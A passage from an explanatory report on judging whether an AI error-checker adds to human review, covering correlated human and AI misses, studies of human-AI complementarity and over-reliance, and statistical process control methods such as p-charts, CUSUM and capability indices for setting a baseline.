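h × a + ρ × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the AI is no more likely to miss an error that staff have missed than one they have caught. It is positive if both tend to miss the same errors, for example because some are hard for anyone to spot.

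With h = 0.30 and a = 0.20, 6% of errors get through both checks if misses are independent. A correlation of 0.4 adds 0.4 × 0.183, or 7.3 points, for a total of about 13%. The shadow-mode results above have this correlation, since 18 of the 134 errors escaped both checks, compared with the eight expected if misses were independent. The table also includes the case where staff relax once they know an AI is checking and their catch rate drops to 50%.

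| Staff catch rate | Correlation | Errors that escape | Faulty orders a month | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, no AI | – | 30% | 800 | 2.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 6% | 160 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 13% | 360 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 270 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 18% | 480 | 1.2% |

The AI helps in every row, but a vendor who multiplied the two miss rates would predict 160 faulty orders a month, when the true number might be three times as high. At a correlation of 0.4, staff who catch 70% of all errors catch only a third of the errors the AI misses.

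If staff act on every correct flag, the share of errors that escape can't exceed the AI's miss rate. Here that limit is 20%, so even if staff stopped doing their own checks, fewer errors would escape than the 30% that escaped before. With an AI that caught only 60% of errors, 40% would escape if staff stopped checking. Staff may also dismiss correct flags. If they wrongly dismissed one in five of the flags on errors they had missed, the 6% in the first AI row would become almost 11%.

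Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an AI should be judged by what it adds to a human check. He objects to a laboratory-safety benchmark that judged models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards, since a model that misses many hazards can still catch some that people overlook. In his example, a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%. He multiplies their miss rates to get a 6% chance that both miss a hazard, which is 14 points lower than for the person alone. If their misses had a correlation of 0.4, the gain would be less than seven points.

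Radpour accepts that his argument depends on human and AI errors being only weakly correlated, which he expects because software doesn't get tired or lose concentration. That expectation is reasonable for lapses of attention but less so for hazards that are hard to recognise.

### What happened when AI helped 416 raters

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question on safety-related tasks. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and whether factual answers were correct, among other tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the accuracy figures don't describe ordinary work.

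At least three people rated each item in each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the human answer. In the first condition, raters worked alone. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the third, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and filled in the rest themselves.

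Working alone, people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, so a person was a more useful second opinion than another model. The 0.41 figure is the best available reason for using 0.4 in the pharmacy example, but it's a rough guide because it comes from pooling easy datasets with hard ones, which raises the correlation, and it covers all wrong answers, including false alarms.

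Assistance hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 61.7% when people saw Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% when they worked through Gemini's parts. On items the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini. But people became much worse at correcting the model, and accuracy on items it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini. For Sonnet, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On detailed plans that were unsafe for a robot to carry out, raters working alone were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for those with assistance.

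Part of the explanation is that raters stuck with the model's preferred answer even when a better one was on the screen. On the deception task, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a suggestion chose the right one. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they may have been persuaded by its reasons or found the same wrong answer attractive on their own. Gemini often left raters little to do. On a test of cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

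Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. However, a less able group of raters would probably have done worse on every kind of item, whereas the assisted raters did better on items the model got right and worse on items it got wrong. Reliance on the model explains this pattern more easily. The study doesn't show whether that reliance fades when the AI is taken away or becomes a lasting loss of skill, which a later section considers.

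The researchers also found two faults in their own human baseline. Because of early data, one dataset averaged 7.26 unassisted ratings per question but only about 3.15 assisted ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, so people working alone looked better than they should have. On another dataset, the software had silently discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of how raters had typed them, but only 0.08% of Gemini-assisted answers. The discarded answers accounted for most of Gemini's apparent advantage on that dataset. The researchers corrected both faults, but either could easily occur in a workplace where the AI changes how staff record their decisions.

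A group vote also makes the human check look stronger than a check by one person would be. On the cultural test, groups of three were right on 71.0% of items and individuals on 60.2%. A pharmacy where one person checks each order should measure the share of errors that one person catches.

Lester and colleagues' randomised trial gives weaker evidence on the same point. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong fill, pharmacists caught 91.8% with a version that showed only its verdict and 96.1% with one that also showed its uncertainty, compared with 81.2% without help. When the AI approved a wrong fill, they caught 76.7% with the first version and 83.3% with the second, but these are only 23 and 25 correct answers out of 30, because each version had 15 pharmacists who each saw two such cases. The effect of false alarms is clearer, because each pharmacist saw 16. When the AI rejected a correct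 fill, pharmacists' acceptance rate fell from 94.6% to 81.2% with the verdict alone and 86.2% with the uncertainty shown.

### Measuring overlap between clinicians and models

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before adopting a language model, hospitals measure how often it and their clinicians are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians record their own diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, the model receives the same information, and evaluators score both against a standard chosen in advance. They then sort the cases by whether both were right, both were wrong, or only one was wrong. Two models can each be 90% accurate while one fails on the same cases as the clinicians and the other gets those cases right.

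In their worked example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the observed rate is 2.1 times as high. The correlation between the clinician's and the model's errors is only about 0.10, so even a weak association can double the number of shared errors when errors are rare.

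Showing that errors are independent takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence, and collecting more data if the uncertainty range includes that threshold. By their calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000, which is more cases than most hospitals could have experts judge.

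The proposal is a framework without results, and its authors know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases. Studies of written test cases give some reason for optimism. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, language models left out the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The physicians still missed it in most of these cases, as did the raters in the study by Shi and colleagues when the model was wrong.

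Any independence between the clinician and the model may disappear once they see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. In another trial they cite, physicians who received incorrect advice from a model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI.

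They recommend that clinicians judge first or in parallel with the model, and that a second clinician settle disagreements. However, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) found that pharmacists lost slightly more trust in an AI when it wrongly challenged a decision they had already made than when it showed the same mistaken advice from the start. The study did not report catch rates, but staff who lose trust in an AI may begin to dismiss its correct flags.

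### A simulation that starts from measured errors

SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food, has a better baseline than most organisations considering AI oversight. Every month, state auditors draw a random sample of households, re-examine their files, interview them again and work out what each should have received. The payment error rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. From as early as October 2027, states with rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits.

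In response, some states ask experienced staff to double-check selected cases before paying. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated how an AI that flags possible mistakes might help them. The simulation took its errors from the auditors' records, which give the size, location and cause of each one. Chohlas-Wood used the causes to estimate which errors an AI could detect at all. For example, it might notice that a caseworker had mistyped the wages from a payslip, but not that an applicant had a job that appeared in none of the documents.

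This baseline has limits. *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, from APHSA, the association of state human-services agencies, notes that the auditors ignore discrepancies below a threshold, currently $58, and may work months later with information the caseworker never had. The rate therefore includes errors that no check at the time could have caught. The public records also leave out households that turned out to be ineligible, so Chohlas-Wood's starting rates are generally a few points below the official ones.

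Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could see, that 80% of its flags would be real errors, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors flagged, each independently of the others. An error that the AI could see thus had a 64% chance of being corrected. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that, without a flag, a reviewer looking through one part of a case, such as earned income, would have a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

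With these figures, combining AI flags with a statistical model that ranks cases by risk brought error rates below 6% in 26 of the 27 high-error jurisdictions. The risk model alone did so in 25 and the AI alone in 19. Where both the combination and the risk model alone succeeded, the risk model alone typically required about seven times as much spending on reviews.

The number of places where the AI succeeded alone ranged from 14, when it could detect a narrow list of errors, to all 27, when the list was broad. When Chohlas-Wood raised the chance that an unaided reviewer corrects the errors from 50% to 80%, the risk model reached the target everywhere and cost 2.8 times as much as the combination, down from seven times.

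States could replace these assumptions with measurements. The auditors have already worked out the right payment for thousands of sampled households, so a state could give the original case files separately to reviewers and to an AI and record which errors each one finds.

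## Is the human process steady enough to serve as a baseline?

A baseline estimates the error rate the pharmacy would have had without the AI, so it is useful only if past months are a guide to later ones. An average can hide changes in the rate. Suppose the invented pharmacy's error rate was 1.5% in the first half of last year and 2.5% in the second, for a yearly average of 2.0%. If the pharmacy then installs an AI and records 2.0%, it will report no change, even though the rate just before was 2.5%. Until someone finds out why the rate rose, nobody can say what it would have been the next month without the AI.

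*Closing the Fluid Gap* describes a project to get hospitals to order a recommended intravenous fluid. At one of its three sites, the share of orders for the fluid rose from about 20% to 44% during the baseline period, after a national guideline came out, and reached about 96% after the project's changes. The gain is 52 percentage points measured from the later baseline rate and 76 from the earlier one. Measured from the average of the whole baseline, the gain would fall in between, depending on how much data the team happened to collect before the guideline.

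*Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement* (Benneyan, 2001) calls predictions from an unstable process "invalid and misleading". That is right for a rate that jumps about for unknown reasons, but too strong for one that has been falling smoothly, because an analyst can project the trend forward, as a later section explains.

### Common-cause and special-cause variation

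Walter Shewhart, at Bell Laboratories, worked out in the 1920s how to tell a steady process from an unsteady one. He started from the observation that even a steady process gives varying results. Mohammed (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, illustrates this by writing the letter "a" seven times with the same hand and pen. No two letters are identical, but trying to learn from the best one would be a mistake, since he wrote all seven under the same conditions. An eighth "a" is plainly different because he wrote it with his left hand, a cause that someone could discover.

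Common-cause variation is the scatter that a stable process produces by itself, like the differences among the seven letters. Special-cause variation is too large or too patterned to be ordinary scatter and has a specific cause, such as a power cut or a new group of staff. Shewhart separated the two because they call for different responses. Managers can reduce common-cause variation only by changing the process, and asking staff to explain an ordinary bad month wastes their time. The sensible response to a special cause is to find it. Any rule for telling the two apart will sometimes lead people to look for a special cause that isn't there and sometimes lead them to miss a real one. Shewhart judged that limits three standard deviations on either side of the average gave a reasonable balance between those mistakes.

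Benneyan, Lloyd and Plsek (2003), in *Statistical process control as a tool for research and healthcare improvement*, describe interventions as deliberate attempts to introduce a special cause. An AI checker that works should therefore push the error rate outside the range the human process produced before. This comparison requires a stable human process, because an unstable one has no predictable range.

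A stable process may still be a bad one. Benneyan gives the example of a hospital where half of all medications cause an injury, month after month. The next section covers capability indices, which are used to judge whether a steady rate is good enough.

### A p-chart for the pharmacy

A control chart plots a measure over time, with a centre line at the average and limits on either side. The pharmacy's audits measure the proportion of orders with an error, so the right version is a p-chart.

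Suppose the auditors have 25 months of records, with 1,000 errors in 50,000 audited orders. The centre line is the total number of errors divided by the total number of orders, or 2.0%. The standard error is the typical distance between one month's rate and the centre line when only chance is at work. With 2,000 orders a month it is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points.

The limits are three standard errors either side of the centre line:

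2.0% ± 3 × 0.31 points, or about 1.06% and 2.94%.

A month with between 22 and 58 errors is therefore inside the limits. In an earlier example, managers bought an AI checker after a month with 52 errors. That month was well within the limits, so the managers would have had no reason to act on it if they had used the chart. The limits are wider when the audit is smaller. In a month when the auditors read only 1,000 orders, they would be 0.67% and 3.33%.

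For data that follow a bell curve, a stable process puts a point outside the limits 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 months. The chance of at least one such false alarm among 25 points is 1 − 0.9973²⁵, or 6.5%. Limits at two standard errors would make each point a false alarm about 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one in 25 would be 72%. (Benneyan and colleagues print 27.7%, but their formula gives 72.3%.)

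### A fall that no single month reveals

Suppose the AI cuts the true error rate to 1.5%. The auditors will then find about 30 errors a month, which is above the lower limit. They will find 21 or fewer, enough to fall below the limit, in only about 5% of months. On average, the pharmacy would wait about 19 months for a signal, even though a quarter of its errors had disappeared.

Run rules detect such changes sooner by using patterns inside the limits. One common rule signals a change when eight successive points fall on the same side of the centre line. In a stable process, the chance that any particular eight months all fall below the line is about 1 in 256. Once the true rate is 1.5%, each month has about a 95% chance of falling below 2.0%, so there is roughly a 70% chance that the first eight months all do. The rule takes about ten months on average to signal this change. Another rule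 signals when two out of three successive points are more than two standard errors from the centre on the same side, which here means below 1.37%. It would take eight or nine months on average.

Each added rule brings more false alarms. On a stable process, the eight-point rule gives one about every 255 months, and a pharmacy that used it alongside the limits would see one about every 150 months. The rules also vary between textbooks and between types of chart. Mohammed counts eight points in a row as a signal on a control chart but six on a run chart, a simpler plot with a median line and no limits. An evaluator should choose the rules before the AI starts, since anyone who tries enough of them afterwards will probably find one that gives a signal. If a run of eight low months began three months before the AI started, something else was probably already lowering the rate.

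Small audits make improvement harder to see. With an error rate of 2.0% and fewer than about 440 orders a month, the lower limit drops to zero, so even a month with no errors can't fall below it. Benneyan notes that, ironically, monitoring a better process takes more data. At an error rate of 0.1%, the pharmacy would have to audit about 9,000 orders a month to have a lower limit above zero.

### Charts for other kinds of data

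The p-chart suits cases that either have an error or do not. Other data need other charts.

| Data | Chart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a yes-or-no result | p | Audited orders with a missed error |
| Events per unit of exposure, where one patient can have several | u | Falls per 1,000 patient-days |
| One measurement per period | Individuals (I or XmR) | Daily blood pressure of one patient |
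| Number of cases between rare events | g | Operations between infections |
| Time between rare events | t | Days between harmful errors |

The standard error on a u-chart is the square root of the ratio of the average rate to the amount of exposure. The limits on an individuals chart are the average plus or minus 2.66 times the average absolute difference between consecutive points.

Charts of the gaps between events are useful when the rate is below about 1%, because monthly counts would then be mostly zeros and ones. A higher point means a longer gap, which is better. If a harmful error reaches a patient every 90 days on average, one gap in twenty will last longer than 270 days by chance alone. Nine months without harm after a pharmacy installs an AI is therefore encouraging, but not strong evidence of improvement.

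Many hospitals use the individuals chart for everything because it is simple, but it treats every point as equally precise. In *The I′-chart*, Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) show how this can mislead, using monthly averages of long-term blood sugar in children at a diabetes clinic. The clinic saw far fewer children than usual in April 2020, the first month of Denmark's Covid lockdown, and that month's average was above the upper limit, which suggested a special cause. Their new version of the chart adjusts the limits for the number of patients, and the April point falls inside them. They recommend it whenever sample sizes vary, though they have tested its response to only one size of change.

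Plotting the same data on two charts can expose a fault that neither reveals alone. Mohammed retells a case from W. Edwards Deming, who popularised Shewhart's methods, in which a factory's daily share of defective goods looked stable on both a p-chart and an individuals chart. The p-chart limits, which allow for ordinary chance, ran from about 3% to 15%, but the figures varied less than chance would predict, so the individuals chart gave limits of about 6% and 12%. The inspector had falsified the figures because he feared the plant would close if defects passed 10%. The pharmacy can make the same check on its baseline. Its monthly count should have a standard deviation of about six errors, so if the auditors report between 38 and 42 every month, someone should look at how they are counting.

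### Setting the limits, then watching

Control charting has two phases. In the first, which Benneyan calls trial charting, analysts draw a chart from past data and investigate any signals. When they find a special cause, they remove it from the process, drop the affected months from the data and recalculate the limits. They repeat this until the remaining points look stable. In the second phase, they keep the limits fixed and compare each new month's result with them.

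In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) calculated the rate of babies born with low Apgar scores, a measure of a newborn's condition, from 2001 to 2004 and used it as the baseline for monitoring deliveries in 2005.

The limits have to stay fixed once the AI starts. If the pharmacy recalculated its centre line after 25 months at 2.0% and 12 months at 1.5%, the line would drop to about 1.84%, and the AI's effect would look smaller. A month should be removed from the baseline only when someone has found a cause that would have affected the rate in either direction, such as a failed computer system. If managers drop the months that look unusually good and keep the bad ones, the baseline will be too high and the AI's effect will look larger than it is.

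Mohammed advises having 20 to 25 points before calculating limits, and Benneyan advises 25 to 35 before concluding that a process is stable. Collecting that many takes two to three years with monthly data and six to nine with quarterly data. A pharmacy that wants to start sooner could audit 500 orders a week and have 25 points in six months. But the weekly limits would be much wider, about 0.1% and 3.9%, and half a year of data is too little to show whether errors rise every winter.

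Standard charts also assume that each point is independent of the last. Mohammed describes a hospital team in Sheffield that left the run rules out of its chart of daily bed occupancy because many of today's patients will still be in bed tomorrow.

### Limits that are too narrow

The p-chart formula assumes that the true error rate is the same every month and that the audited rate varies only by chance. This assumption matters most when samples are very large. If software could audit all 40,000 of the pharmacy's orders, the standard error would shrink to 0.07 points and the limits would be 1.79% and 2.21%. A small real difference between months, such as a few extra complicated prescriptions, could then put a month outside the limits.

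Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues (2013) warn in *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes* that standard charts of attribute data often put most points outside the limits when samples are very large. An evaluator might then credit the AI with an improvement that is only normal variation.

The statistician David Laney's p′-chart widens the limits to match the variation that actually occurs between months. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the calculation. For each month, subtract the centre line from the rate and divide by the standard error, which gives a score z. Then take the average difference between successive scores and divide it by 1.128 to get σ_z. The new limits are

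centre line ± 3 × standard error × σ_z.

If chance explains all the variation, σ_z is about 1 and the limits stay the same. If σ_z is 2.5 for the pharmacy's 40,000 orders, the limits become about 1.5% and 2.5%. A fall to 1.5% would then be right at the lower limit, even though the software reads twenty times as many orders as the auditors did. Past a certain point, reading more orders per month does not narrow the limits, because the underlying error rate itself varies.

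The problem can also arise in smaller samples. The intravenous-fluid project had only 825 baseline orders across three sites, but its team found more variation than expected by chance and switched to a p′-chart.

*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* treats excess variation as a sign that analysts are missing something, and recommends correcting the limits statistically only as a last resort. The paper discusses charts that compare areas rather than months, but its advice is also reasonable for a baseline. The pharmacy should first check whether the bad months share a cause, such as holiday staffing. If it can't find one, wider limits are safer, because narrow ones would make almost any new system look effective.

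### CUSUM and risk-adjusted charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from the target over time, so a modest but lasting change builds into a large total. To watch for a fall in the pharmacy's errors, let x be the number found in month i, and calculate

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + 40 − x_i − K).

The total never drops below zero, and a total above a threshold H is a signal. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual defaults as half a standard deviation for K and four standard deviations for H. For the pharmacy these are about 3.1 and 25 errors. If the true rate falls to 1.5%, each month adds an average of 40 − 30 − 3.1 = 6.9, and the total passes 25 in the fourth month. Allowing for scatter, the average wait for a signal is between four and five months, compared with ten for the eight-point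 rule. False alarms of a fall would be about as rare as with the p-chart and the eight-point rule together.

A CUSUM can also update after every case. The version in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* compares two possible error rates, θ₀ and θ₁. A case with an error adds log(θ₁/θ₀) to the score, and a case without one adds log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)). With θ₀ at 2.0% and θ₁ at 1.5%, each case without an error adds 0.005 and each error subtracts 0.288, so the score rises only if there are more than about 56 error-free cases for every error.

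A surgeon who takes harder cases will have more deaths than an equally skilled surgeon who takes easier ones. Risk-adjusted charts allow for this by replacing the single rate θ₀ with each patient's predicted risk, an approach that *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* credits to Steiner and colleagues. If p is the predicted risk and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds log(2/(1 + p)) to the chart's score. That is 0.68 for a patient with a 1% risk and 0.29 for one with a 50% risk.

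CUSUM charts are a good choice for quickly detecting a change that is expected to be small and lasting. In simulations of doctors ordering unnecessary bone scans, *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found that a p-chart took 23.0 quarters on average to detect a change, two kinds of CUSUM took 6.7 and 7.2, and a chart of a moving average weighted towards recent results took 5.5. However, a CUSUM doesn't display the error rate, so it is harder for managers to read. A pharmacy could use a p-chart to show that its baseline is stable and a CUSUM to look for the AI's effect.

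### Criticisms from health care

Hospitals often draw control charts badly. Mohammed cites a review of 64 published charts, of which 48.4% had too few data points and 43.7% made no correction for skewed data. He calls for more training and statistical help. Software can also do the calculations, and one London health trust now has over 100,000 automated charts. But with that many charts, a false-alarm rate of 0.27% would produce about 270 false signals each time every chart gained a point.

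Risk adjustment has attracted sharper criticism. In a review of 52 comparisons between quality of care and risk-adjusted death rates, better care went with lower death rates in only about half. A British heart hospital received a warning letter after 46 deaths when the risk model had predicted 27.8. Its senior staff called the alert spurious, and their audit department spent more than 50 hours responding to it. Mohammed replies that a signal should only start an investigation. He recommends checking the data first, then the mix of patients, and only later the quality of care and the staff. Investigators who took this approach with two family doctors whose patients had high death rates found that the doctors had many patients in nursing homes, which the risk model had ignored.

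Another objection is that charts don't improve care by themselves. The best evidence in their favour is a French trial by Duclos and colleagues, described by Mohammed, which randomly assigned 40 hospitals to usual care or to quarterly control charts of their surgical results. Major complications fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the hospitals with charts, or about one fewer for every 114 patients. Those hospitals also received training days and held regular team meetings, so the trial tested all three measures together. It supports using charts to help run a surgical department, but has less bearing on whether they can measure the effect of an AI.

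The main limitation for that purpose is that a signal shows a change but not its cause, which could be another project that began in the same month.

### Charting the AI and charting the whole process

Researchers have begun applying the same charts to AI systems in use. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, propose that hospitals set up teams to do this. Their example is a model that predicts blood pressure. Some of its error is common-cause variation, because blood pressure is hard to predict. A change in how the hospital treats low blood pressure would be a special cause, and could make the model's predictions worse from then on.

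Prathapan and colleagues, some of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested a CUSUM chart on an AI that reads mammograms. Halfway through 120 simulated days, they began passing the images through a filter, which raised the share of cancer-free scans the AI correctly cleared from 83.7% to 87.6%. With the default settings, the chart detected the change in about three days on average and gave a false alarm about every 285 days. The researchers included only cancer-free scans because cancers are rare, so the chart couldn't show whether the filter also made the AI miss more tumours.

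A follow-up, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), found that a CUSUM can work without data on which patients have cancer, by tracking how often the AI calls a scan negative. This is practical because the true answer may take months to arrive, but a change in that rate could reflect different patients as easily as a worse model. Monitoring of any kind still seems uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

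A chart of the AI's accuracy can't show whether the whole process became safer. In the earlier pharmacy example, the error rate rose from 0.9% to 1.2% when staff relaxed because an AI was checking too. The AI still caught 80% of errors, so its accuracy chart would have stayed flat.

Feng and colleagues point out that when staff act on a correct warning and prevent the emergency, the warning looks like a false alarm, so a more effective AI will appear to degrade faster. In an invented example, an AI warns about 100 patients, 80 of whom would have had a dangerous drop in blood pressure, and staff prevent 60 of those drops. Only 20 of the 100 warnings now seem to have been right, so a chart of the AI's accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, while a chart of dangerous drops per patient would show a large improvement.

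A hospital needs the AI's chart to know when to repair or retrain the AI. To support a claim that safety improved, it needs the chart of the whole process, which for the pharmacy is the p-chart of audited orders. That chart includes points from before the AI arrived, whereas the AI's own record begins when someone first runs it.

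## How good is the human process, and how much data does it take to know?

A control chart can show that a process is steady, but not whether it is good enough. Engineers judge that with capability indices, which compare the spread of a process with the limits it has to meet. These indices come from manufacturing and suit some hospital measures much better than others.

### Cp, Cpk, Pp and Ppk

Let μ be the average of a measurement and σ its standard deviation, and let LSL and USL be the lower and upper limits it has to stay within. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, from the US standards agency, gives two main indices:

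Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ.

Cp compares the width of the permitted range with six standard deviations, which cover 99.73% of a bell curve. Cp does not depend on the average, whereas Cpk measures the distance from the average to the nearer limit. In NIST's example the limits are 8 and 20 and the standard deviation is 2, so Cp is 1.0 and the process would just fit if its average were 14. Its average is 16, so Cpk is 0.67. Industry treats 1.0 as the minimum for routine work and prefers 1.33, according to *Mistaken assumptions drive new Six Sigma model off the road* (Westgard, Bayat and Westgard, 2018).

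Pp and Ppk have the same formulas as Cp and Cpk but use a different standard deviation. Cp and Cpk use the short-term spread, estimated from measurements taken close together. Pp and Ppk use the spread of all the data, including any differences between shifts, days and seasons. Cpk therefore describes what a process could do without drift, while Ppk describes its actual performance. A baseline should use Ppk because drift affects patients too.

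The short-term spread is also harder to estimate than the overall spread. When analysts calculate it from the differences between consecutive measurements, 50 measurements estimate it about as precisely as 31 estimate the overall spread, according to the formula in *Capability Indices for Normal Distributions*, a guide to the statistics program JMP.

### Urgent orders with a 60-minute limit

Suppose the invented pharmacy has to check urgent orders within 60 minutes. Its checks take 42 minutes on average, with an overall standard deviation of 8. No order can be too early, so only the upper limit matters:

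Ppk = (60 − 42) / (3 × 8) = 0.75.

The limit is 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so about 1.2% of orders would be late if the times followed a bell curve. If the standard deviation within a single shift were only 6 minutes, Cpk would be 1.0, which corresponds to 0.13% of orders being late. A manager who quoted that percentage would understate the number of late orders by a factor of nine.

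These figures are estimates, and small samples make them very rough. NIST gives an approximate 95% interval for n measurements:

Ppk ± 1.96 × √(1/(9n) + Ppk²/(2(n − 1))).

The table shows the interval for a measured Ppk of 0.75, and the share of late orders at each end of it.

| Orders timed | 95% interval for Ppk | Share of orders late |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| 100 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 0.4% to 3.0% |
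| 1,000 | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.9% to 1.6% |

With 50 orders, the pharmacy can't tell whether one order in 24 is late or one in 360. If it timed another 50 after installing an AI and got a Ppk of 0.90, the implied late share would drop from 1.2% to 0.35%, but chance could easily produce a drop that size. NIST recommends at least 100 measurements for a capability study.

The pharmacy could instead count the late orders. If 12 of 1,000 were late, the usual interval for a proportion would run from about 0.5% to 1.9%, wider than the table's. The index is more precise only because it assumes the times follow a bell curve, and it is wrong when they don't.

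### Why stability comes first

The idea of process capability dates from Western Electric's 1956 quality handbook. Michel Baudin's blog (2023) quotes the handbook's definition, "The natural behavior of the process after unnatural disturbances are eliminated", which assumes that someone has already found and removed the special causes. NIST likewise defines capability indices only for a process that is in control.

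Ppk also requires a stable process, even though it includes drift. Suppose urgent orders took 40 minutes on average for ten months and 52 minutes for the last two, after an experienced pharmacist left, with a standard deviation of 6.6 minutes in both periods. The average for the year is 42, the overall standard deviation is 8, and Ppk is still 0.75. But about 0.1% of orders were late in the first ten months, and about 11% are late now. If an AI arrived next, neither a Ppk of 0.75 nor a late rate of 1.2% would be a fair baseline for it. The analyst should draw the control chart first and calculate an index only if the process looks stable.

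### Skewed times and convenient limits

Waiting and working times rarely follow a bell curve, because a task can't take less than zero minutes but can take many hours when something goes wrong. *Using laboratory data to categorise CD4 laboratory turn-around-time performance* (Coetzee, Cassim and Glencross, 2018) analysed 3.49 million blood tests for people with HIV in South Africa. The laboratories had 48 hours to report each result. The median was 17 hours and the mean 22, but one result in a hundred took 117 hours or more, and 6.8% missed the target. A bell curve with the same mean and interquartile range would put only about 0.6% past 48 hours. The paper recommends reporting the median, the 75th percentile and the share of results within the target, none of which depends on the shape of the curve.

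Skewed data can also make a capability index misleading. *A Quality Improvement Intervention Reduces the Time to Administration of Stat Medications* (Stephen, Moran and colleagues, 2017) studied urgent drug orders for children at a Saudi hospital, where the limit was 30 minutes. After the hospital changed its procedures, orders took 40.7 minutes on average, so any capability index would be negative, yet 49% were on time. If the times followed a bell curve, that average and on-time rate would require a standard deviation of several hours, but the slowest order took 200 minutes. The mismatch arose partly because the data mixed two processes. Drugs stocked on the ward took 24.0 minutes on average and those from the pharmacy took 52.5, so a single index would describe neither.

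NIST suggests transforming skewed data until they look normal, or using an index based on percentiles. The percentile index needs a lot of data, because it depends on the value that only one measurement in 740 exceeds. *Long-term performance evaluation of a 1.5T MR-Linac using statistical process control techniques*, a study of a radiotherapy machine, adjusts Ppk for the share of measurements above the average. A pharmacy that only wants to know how many orders are late can count them instead.

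The choice of limit matters as much as the shape of the data. If the pharmacy relaxed its limit from 60 minutes to 70, its Ppk would rise from 0.75 to 1.17 even if no order were checked faster. *Statistical process control and verifying positional accuracy of a cobra motion couch* tested a moving radiotherapy couch against limits of both 2 mm and 1 mm either side of the target, because no protocol supplied a limit. Halving the permitted range halves Cp for the same data. In the study of the radiotherapy machine, the limits came partly from the vendor's reference data. A limit from the company selling the equipment is not a neutral test, and an AI vendor's target wouldn't be either.

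Stephen and colleagues call their 30-minute limit an "informal standard" and question whether many of the late orders were urgent. The organisation should base its limit on how delay affects patients, and set it before anyone sees the data.

An index can also hide a real improvement when a process is far from its limit. Ortiz-Barrios and Alfaro-Saiz (2020), in *An integrated approach for designing in-time and economically sustainable emergency care networks*, calculated one for a public emergency unit that was supposed to see patients within 30 minutes. The average wait was 201.6 minutes and the index was −0.73. Three months after the unit reorganised its laboratory and imaging work, the average wait had fallen to 103.1 minutes, but the index was −0.45 and 92% of patients still waited too long, down from 98.5%. The researchers called the unit's performance catastrophic both times.

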